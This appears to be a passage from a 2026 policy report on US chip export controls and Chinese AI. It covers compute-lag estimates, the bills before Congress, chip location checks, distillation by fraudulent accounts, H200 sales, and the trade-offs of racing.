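Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba also expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Alibaba also designs AI chips, so a rule that hurts its cloud business could help it sell those chips.

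In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried about China's lack of advanced chips, and that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Ren had an incentive to sound confident, because Huawei sells the chips that would replace Nvidia's and he was speaking to Xi. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, told The Cipher Brief that the 2028 date was not credible for the most advanced chips.

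Companies' behaviour is better evidence of a chip shortage than their statements. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Buyers wouldn't wait that long if they already had enough chips.

### What changed after each rule

Export controls can take years to affect AI models. When US officials wrote the October 2022 controls, they expected Chinese buyers to be left with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia could turn finished A100s into A800s, which the rule allowed it to sell there, by blowing tiny electrical fuses. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended. It closed the loophole ten months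 later.

DeepSeek released V3 more than two years after that first rule, but trained it on H800s, which the rule had allowed. V3's success is therefore weak evidence of what a stricter rule would have done.

Companies can also stockpile before a rule takes effect. The US plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, four months before the restriction began. Industry sources told Allen that Huawei had built up at least a year's supply by then.

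The lag in months shows no clear break after any of these rules. DeepSeek's training runs may be a better clue. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used in AI was growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate it would have grown more than sevenfold in the 16 months between V3 and V4, but DeepSeek's pretraining compute only tripled. A chip shortage could explain the slower growth, though DeepSeek may also have chosen a smaller run.

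Moonshot's models suggest that the controls did not slow the company. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4, K3 took about seven times as much compute as K2 had a year earlier. However, US officials allege that Moonshot had access to chips barred by the controls.

The November 2026 rule had some effects within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia, according to Ho.

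Any effect on models will take longer to appear. The Associated Press reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max the same week. Alibaba must have trained the model before the rule. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) describes a slowdown only as a possibility.

Limits on users are just as hard to link to one rule. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in November that DeepSeek was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who didn't pay. DeepSeek was saving compute, but it isn't clear from the reports whether the new rule caused the shortage. American companies also run short of chips. In early 2025, OpenAI said it would have to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it didn't have enough.

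Even if the gap were much wider in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether chip controls were the reason. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American developers are cracking down on distillation at the same time as Washington restricts chips. Either change could cause Chinese models to fall further behind.

### Converting lost compute into months

Most published estimates count the chips China did without, not the months it lost. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress in 2025, examines orders by three Chinese companies for 1.3 million H20 chips, worth over $16 billion. The institute, which wanted Washington to block the sale, said the orders were more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI computing cluster.

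That comparison is by number of chips, but an H20 calculates only about 15 per cent as fast as an H100. The order was equivalent to about 194,000 H100s in calculating speed, or roughly one Colossus, and to about 1.55 million in memory speed, which matters more for serving users. Beijing also discouraged buyers, so US policy was not the only reason China bought so few H20s.

Before the November 2026 rule, the institute's more recent projection was that the chip capacity Chinese companies rent abroad would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule stopped all of that growth, Chinese companies would miss out on 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. This assumes that the data centres would have been built on time and that nobody gets a licence or finds a way around the rule.

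A simple formula gives a rough idea of what such losses mean in months. Allen cites estimates that compute was growing 4.6-fold a year and that better methods made each unit of compute three times as useful. Together, these make the effective compute behind the best models grow 13.8-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods but k times less compute would then trail by

12 × log(k) / log(13.8) months.

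| Loss of compute | k | Extra lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Half | 2 | 3.2 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 6.3 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 10.5 |
| 98 per cent | 50 | 17.9 |

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI compute. By this formula, losing all of it would delay them by less than two months. The delay would be longer for a company that trains mainly on rented chips, and it would grow if American companies kept adding chips faster.

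According to Allen, Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute to get the same results, because they use H800s instead of H100s. That would mean a delay of three to six months. But by the time DeepSeek trained V3, its chips did about as many calculations per hour as Meta's H100s, so the company had apparently overcome most of that disadvantage.

The formula can also exaggerate the delay. DeepSeek V4's pretraining took about one fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Under the formula, that gap implies a lag of nearly 18 months, but CAISI measured eight. The formula doesn't account for how much a follower can learn from the leader, so it is better for comparing compute losses of different sizes than for predicting the delay.

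### Miller's and Allen's judgements

In July 2025, Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, assessed the controls in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. He looked separately at Chinese chipmaking, the quality of Chinese models and China's share of the market for AI infrastructure.

Miller thinks the controls have badly hurt Chinese chipmaking. Without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. He thinks SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. EUV machines alone are not enough, since Intel has them and still trails TSMC, but SMIC would also have had strong government support and a large home market.

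Some of Miller's evidence is out of date. He cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, though SMIC may not have made the silicon for all of them.

Miller found that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models. He also found that Chinese companies had built almost no AI data centres abroad with Chinese chips. The only example he could find was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government announced and then retracted.

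Allen told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that, without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He had given his reasons in an earlier paper. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies already produced more AI patents than American ones and spent nearly as much on data centres. Nvidia also couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one.

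The main weakness in this argument is the cost. At the prices Allen gives, a million leading chips would cost $25 billion to $60 billion, not counting the building and power supply. China's main cloud providers together invested less than $40 billion in 2025. They would surely have spent more if they could have bought the chips, and the state could have helped. Allen's argument makes a stronger China plausible, but it doesn't show that China would have overtaken the United States.

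### The argument that the controls backfired

Critics say the controls forced Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently and to make their own chips. Daniel Castro, for example, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that US chip strategy is hurting America (Castro, 2026). He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

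*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often programmers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them, which is known as forking. Around major US policy changes, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China, or one extra fork of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

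The timing fits the critics' argument but doesn't prove that the controls were the cause, and Jin and colleagues describe the link only as an association. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and increased interest in language models everywhere. Jin and colleagues also found that both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls.

Allen replies that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to save compute because compute is expensive. High-Flyer had worked for years to make its computers faster for trading. He accepts that the controls influenced which problems DeepSeek solved, such as how to train on chips with slow connections. But a company with better methods would still rather have more chips. If the controls cut a company's compute to a quarter, its methods would have to be four times as efficient as they would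 otherwise have been to make up the loss.

The evidence on chipmaking supports the critics more. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China made less than 10 per cent of its own AI chips in 2020 and 41 per cent in 2025. Other researchers at CSIS note that, despite years of subsidies, Chinese companies supplied only 10 to 15 per cent of China's chipmaking machines before the controls. They supplied 35 per cent in 2025. Buyers had preferred foreign machines until they feared losing access to them.

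But China's plans to make its own chips are older than the controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports the restrictions, points out that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Allen adds that China came to dominate solar cells without any US export controls on the machines for making them. So American pressure isn't needed to explain why China spends heavily on chips, though it may have increased the spending.

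American restrictions also help explain why China made so few AI chips in 2020. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, in 2019, before Nvidia sold an AI chip built with comparably advanced technology. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. Without that restriction, Chinese chips might have gained market share sooner.

The case of the memory-chip maker YMTC gives both sides some support. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to replacing American technology. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, so the project can't have been a response to controls on the company itself. But Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and YMTC feared it would be next.

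China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, after the controls tightened, even though total investment in chips fell slightly, according to The Cipher Brief. But more spending doesn't always mean more chips. Two Chinese companies described in Allen's paper bought machines because they expected future controls, never used some of them and later sold them to SMIC.

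The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips while making those chips harder to produce. So far the second effect has been larger for advanced chips, since Huawei still makes less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. That could change if China develops its own EUV machines, in which case the controls might have slowed Chinese AI in the 2020s but helped it in the 2030s.

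Allowing chip sales again wouldn't necessarily reverse China's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing blocked most H200s in 2026 even though Washington had approved them, which suggests that China now wants domestic chips whatever the US rules are.

### Effects on models, experiments and users

The evidence that the controls slowed Chinese AI is weakest for China's best models. A developer can put most of its chips into one training run and learn from others' work. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that pushing the frontier takes more and more compute, while matching a given level of ability takes less over time. A country short of compute can therefore stay close behind without being able to lead. Even Allen, who supports the controls, thinks it is unrealistic to expect the US to lead by more than a year or two.

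The controls have probably affected Chinese AI research, but the effect is hard to measure. Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments and other work besides final training runs, so a shortage should mean fewer experiments. Tang's account of slower model training at Tencent fits this. But nobody can count the ideas that Chinese researchers never tested, and a shortage may also have led them to choose their experiments more carefully.

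The evidence is strongest that the controls limit how many users Chinese companies can serve. DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users after R1 made it famous in early 2025. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran out of compute. Moonshot stopped taking subscribers in July 2026, and DeepSeek introduced new limits in November. American companies also face shortages, but they have far more chips.

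RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that how much compute a country has matters more than whether it has the best model. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as much compute, that country can run ten times as many copies. Those copies could write software, assist scientists or do office work, so the country with more compute could gain much more from the same technology.

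Idle data centres complicate this evidence. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused. Many are in medium-sized data centres that can't run models reliably for large numbers of people, so a company can be short of usable compute while other chips sit idle. Miller suggests the controls may have added to the waste by encouraging state-owned companies to buy chips for political reasons, though he says the evidence for this is weak.

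## What governments could do next

Congress is close to tightening the chip controls, though analysts still argue over how much they have slowed Chinese AI. Nvidia and some think tanks would rather let China buy more chips, and others think Washington should pay more attention to who uses American models. The policy disagreement is mainly about how soon AI will become far more powerful, how fast Huawei will improve and whether a lead of a few months matters much.

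### The bills before Congress

Four bills on chip exports had made real progress by 9 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best AI chips to China and let Congress review sales of weaker ones | House committee approved it 42–2 on 21 January; now in the House's final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March; now in the House's final defence bill |
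| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking machines, parts and repairs | House committee approved it on 22 April; now in the House's final defence bill |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Reward people who report smuggling | Senate passed it on 20 May |

None of these measures was law. The defence bill, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. A year earlier, the White House and Nvidia had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, dropped from that year's defence bill. This time Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense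 Bill* (2026).

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some decisions about chip sales away from the president. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a chip such as the H200 for China, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. Commerce would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips. It would also have to refuse them for many weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia couldn't design another chip to fit just under the limit. The ban on the most advanced chips was originally to last two years. Senators cut it to 18 months in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the bill's Senate sponsor.

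Supporters of the bill want to prevent presidents from trading away export controls, as happened with the H20 chip in 2025. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, agreed with a critic who called the bill an attack on presidential authority. Khawam replies that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, and that presidents control exports only because Congress has let them.

Congressional review of H200 sales would probably block very few. It copies the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval without ever stopping a sale, because a president can veto the resolution. But the committees would see each application in advance and could notice a buyer like New Matrix, the company with the empty-looking office.

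### Chipmaking machines and parts

The MATCH Act would ban the sale or repair of machines that Chinese companies can't yet build themselves. The ban would apply anywhere in China except at plants that American or allied companies control. Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) gives the example of immersion lithography machines, the older kind that SMIC uses in place of EUV. The bill would also cut off five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory producer CXMT, from nearly all goods and technical help covered by US export rules.

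American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, who can sell China some of what the Americans can't. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to show progress towards matching the American rules. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would apply US controls to foreign machines that contain American technology, though it could waive the deadline for national security reasons.

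The strongest evidence for this approach is that memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else, and that CXMT could expand its production of high-bandwidth memory 20-fold between 2025 and 2028 if it gets the machines. Unlike a ban on new sales, a ban on repairs could also affect machines that China already has.

China objects to all three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Allies also have reason to resist, because chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. In one concession to them, the House's final text exempts foreign companies' existing plants in China, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report whose headline names Samsung and SK.

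A broader objection is that cutting off foreign chipmaking machines gives Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market. Supporters answer that good tools take many years to develop. Even some critics of the chip controls support limits on machines. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, the think tank ITIF opposes broad limits on chip sales but argues that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

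### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in technical measures that detect smuggling, according to its supporters at FDD Action (2026). A July 2025 draft of the bill left the standards to the Commerce Department (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted computer sends the chip a question that it can answer only with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so

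maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time / 2

If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network could be congested, but a chip whose replies are always slow would be worth inspecting.

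A check like this could have helped with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. But it couldn't find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably moved, unless those chips can run the check after a software update. It also wouldn't show that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia.

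The main objection is that customers won't trust a chip that reports to a foreign government. Beijing used this suspicion against Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Supporters can reply that the check needs only a cryptographic key and a clock, and doesn't have to read anyone's data or switch the chip off. That might satisfy a European buyer, but Beijing has little reason to accept it because it also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

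U.S. Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would reward whistleblowers who give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credible information. BIS has little money for investigations, so a tip from someone inside a server company could save it months of work.

### Controlling who uses American models

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that governments should not concentrate on chips, because smugglers get around the controls and better methods reduce the need for chips. It adds that a country may gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. It recommends that the United States and its allies combine limits on the compute available for training with checks on who rents chips and who can query advanced models. The November 2026 rule on rented chips moved some way towards this.

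Limits on queries would also make distillation harder, but a cap on each account would achieve little. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese developers averaged only about 670 exchanges each, and many honest customers use Claude more than that. Anthropic has to spot accounts that share payment details, ask similar questions or follow the same schedule. American developers could do this better if they shared what they found, since a customer banned from Claude can otherwise move to GPT.

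Governments could require identity checks for heavy users or put companies that distil other developers' models on the Entity List. These measures could help developers even without stopping all copying. If collecting answers takes three months longer, the copy is three months more out of date when it appears. The objection is that the measures would burden every customer, while a determined copier could hire intermediaries to get around them.

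Limits on queries are less useful against misuse of AI in general, because anyone can download a strong Chinese model and ask it whatever they like. With that alternative available, a strict American rule could also send some foreign customers to Chinese developers. Erratic US policy, which Chatham House warns about, could have the same effect, because allies that can't predict Washington's rules have a reason to avoid depending on American models.

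### Selling China older chips

Nvidia and ITIF argue that American chipmakers need Chinese revenue to pay for research. ITIF said in May 2025 that the ban on the H20 alone had cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sacks also argued that if Chinese AI runs on American chips, Washington keeps some leverage and Huawei loses customers.

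The revenue argument looks weaker than it did in 2025. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 台灣大紀元's *輝達營收翻倍 H200晶片斷供中國* (2026). Reuters reported that $2.4 billion of that came from chips sold to China under licence.

The table compares what American companies earn from H200 sales with what China gains. The first column covers that quarter. The second assumes that, within a year, Nvidia sells all the chips the January 2026 rule allows, which Khawam estimates at nearly 900,000. Both columns assume a price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip.

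| | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Full allowance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold | 80,000 to 96,000 | 900,000 |
| Revenue | $2.4 billion | $22.5 to $27 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's revenue | 2 per cent | 5 to 6 per cent |
| US tariff at 25 per cent | $0.6 billion | $5.6 to $6.8 billion |
| Compute compared with Huawei's 2026 output over the same length of time | 36 to 44 per cent | About 100 per cent |
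| Reduction in China's lag | About 6 days | Up to 1.7 months |

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same processor. Khawam says the full allowance is twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. But Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's output alone at 880,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the allowance.

The last row uses the rough formula for converting compute into months. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the estimated 660,000 smuggled ones made up a third of the total. Adding 900,000 multiplies that by 1.45, and

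12 × log(1.45) / log(13.8) ≈ 1.7 months.

China's stock of chips grew during 2026, so the real effect would be smaller. Chinese companies would also use many of the H200s to serve customers, which wouldn't improve their best models.

On these numbers, American companies would earn roughly $13 billion to $16 billion for each month of lead they gave up. Chips that make up a small share of Nvidia's sales make up a large share of China's supply. The gain to the United States could be smaller than the table shows, because Nvidia might have used the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers.

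The argument about dependence relies on H200 sales taking customers from Huawei. They can do that only if Huawei has chips left to sell, and in late 2026 its buyers were waiting more than a year. For now, most imported H200s would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's chips. That could change once Huawei has enough memory to meet demand. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese chip industry leader quoted by Khawam, said openly that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

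Many people in this dispute have money at stake. Chipmakers profit from sales to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared those sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and his company competes with the Chinese developers who would get the chips.

### Building more at home

The United States could also extend its lead by building data centres faster. The largest American companies already invest several times as much as their Chinese rivals. The United States is weaker on electricity, because China has plenty of it and large American data centres can wait years for a grid connection. Faster permits and new transmission lines would help, but only after several years.

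More chip factories in the United States would help protect the US supply of AI chips from a war or blockade around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them. Critics call factory subsidies a gift to rich companies. Supporters answer that no company will pay for protection that mostly benefits everyone else.

American open-weight models would give foreign programmers an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, but Chinese developers could download them too. A government that paid for such models could reduce this risk by keeping them several months behind the best closed ones. They would still have to be good enough to compete with free Chinese models, so the gap couldn't be very long.

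The AI OVERWATCH Act would also let approved American cloud companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without some of the usual licences. Khawam notes that complex licensing could push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

### Agreement with China, and the cost of racing

Some dangers from AI, such as a model that helps criminals attack power grids, would hurt both countries. Supporters of an agreement want the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents, share tests for dangerous abilities and perhaps limit the release of models that have them. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023, and their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but neither step limited what anyone could build.

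A promise to limit training runs would be hard to verify, which is the usual objection to any agreement. Satellites can find large data centres, but they give only a rough idea of the compute inside and cannot show what the chips are training. A promise about releasing weights would be much easier to check, because anyone can see when weights are published. It would also require something developers in both countries have begun to do, which is to limit what they release. Anthropic restricted Mythos, and MiniMax kept some abilities of its M4 model out of the public version.

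Critics of the competition say that racing makes AI more dangerous, because companies that fear losing will test less and release sooner, and governments that fear losing will let them. Supporters of chip controls reply that a lead gives developers time to be careful. Anthropic could limit Mythos to trusted organisations for about two months, while they used it to find and fix security flaws, because no Chinese developer had published an equally capable model.

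That example also shows the limits of the reply. In the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability. An American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer, and chip controls don't slow the competition between them. A lead over China gives the United States time for safety work, but companies are unlikely to use much of that time unless a law or an agreement among them makes their American rivals wait too.

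### China's options

China can keep paying for its own chip industry. ITIF lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $95 billion in total. It also cites Chris Miller's view that China has probably spent as much as the American CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, "virtually every year since 2014". The money hasn't bought China an EUV machine so far, and some of it has paid for chips that sit idle. But with spending on this scale, selling a few billion dollars' worth of H200s to China is unlikely to leave Huawei short of funds.

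Beijing can also decide what its companies buy. Early in 2026 it reportedly told them to buy Chinese chips alongside any H200s. A rule like that guarantees sales for Huawei and gives its engineers more users to learn from. It also sets Chinese AI developers back considerably, since they go without chips such as the H200s left in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese leaders may think independence from American suppliers is worth a few years of slower progress, and Washington's changes of policy have made that view easier to defend.

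Limits on rare earth exports are China's strongest countermeasure. China refines about 90 per cent of these metals, which go into magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced that even foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Weeks later the two countries agreed to a truce in which China suspended the rule for a year and the US suspended its own rule on the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The threat got the US to loosen its export controls, but each use of it also encourages other countries to build mines and refineries, just as chip controls encourage China to build chip factories.

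Releasing models openly is cheaper for China than any of these. It wins users in countries that can't afford American models or don't trust American policy, and Chinese models become more attractive abroad whenever Washington restricts access to American ones. But once the weights are public, Beijing loses control of them and can't take them back if a model turns out to help hackers. That may be why it now wants developers to register before exporting their models.

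### Labelling

Better labour standards would cost AI developers very little. Doubling the pay of basic labellers in Jiangsu would add $2.4 million to $3.2 million to the price of a million hours of work, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on compute for its final training runs in 2024. But a small labelling company couldn't absorb the cost, because its customers haggle over fractions of a fen, so rules would work better if they applied to the developers who buy the labels.

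The US government could require fair pay for labelling in its own AI contracts, including work done abroad. It has already set wage conditions for the chip factories it subsidises. China could enforce its 2022 rules on student interns and make local governments that give labelling bases free premises publish what those bases pay. Tying pay rules to the buyer would reduce the risk that work moves to wherever labour is cheapest, because the same standard would apply in Kenya or Guizhou.

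Training people and publishing datasets would do more for the quality of models. Courses in medicine, engineering or law prepare people for the specialist labelling that developers now pay most for. Governments could also pay experts to label hospital scans or scientific records, remove patients' details, and publish the results, which would help researchers and small companies most. If the datasets were open to everyone, they would help both Chinese and American developers, so neither government could count on them to change who is ahead.

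### What the disagreement depends on

The clearest case for loosening the controls is Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (26 February 2026). The argument starts from a question that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs*: will AI speed up towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every mental task) or level off? If it speeds up, holding China back for even a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, and the strictest possible controls make sense. Brookings thought AI was levelling off, because scaling (training larger models on more data and chips) seemed to have "hit a wall" and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. In that case, strict controls would mostly give the world's biggest chip market to Huawei.

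AI has kept improving since February, contrary to the claim that progress had levelled off. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 157 in late February to 174 in November. That is roughly 24 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. AI models' hacking ability also jumped in the spring.

Faster progress removes the main reason Brookings gave for relaxing the controls, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is close. Brookings is still right that Chinese developers have built strong models despite the controls and that American chipmakers lose sales. But those losses are small compared with Nvidia's total revenue, and the strength of the Chinese models doesn't show what their developers would have built with more chips.

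Even if AI progress had stopped, the country with more compute could still run more copies of an equally good model. This advantage might matter more during a plateau, because neither side could make up for a shortage of chips with a smarter model.

Views on export controls depend just as much on how soon people expect Huawei to match Nvidia. If it will do so soon, controls delay China only briefly, and American companies permanently lose the Chinese market. ITIF took this view in 2025, citing analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match the performance of Nvidia's H100. In DeepSeek's tests, the chip fell well short of that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia in total output through 2028. A forecast that long could easily be wrong, particularly if China gets its own EUV machines working sooner than expected.

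Beliefs about the value of a few months' lead are the hardest to test. A few months can be enough to repair security flaws in important software before attackers get an equally good model. But a factory that takes years to adopt any new system may do just as well with a model six months older. The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a month's lead represents, so people who expect rapid progress tend to think $15 billion a month is too low a price for it. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy could reasonably accept that price for the same H200 sale.
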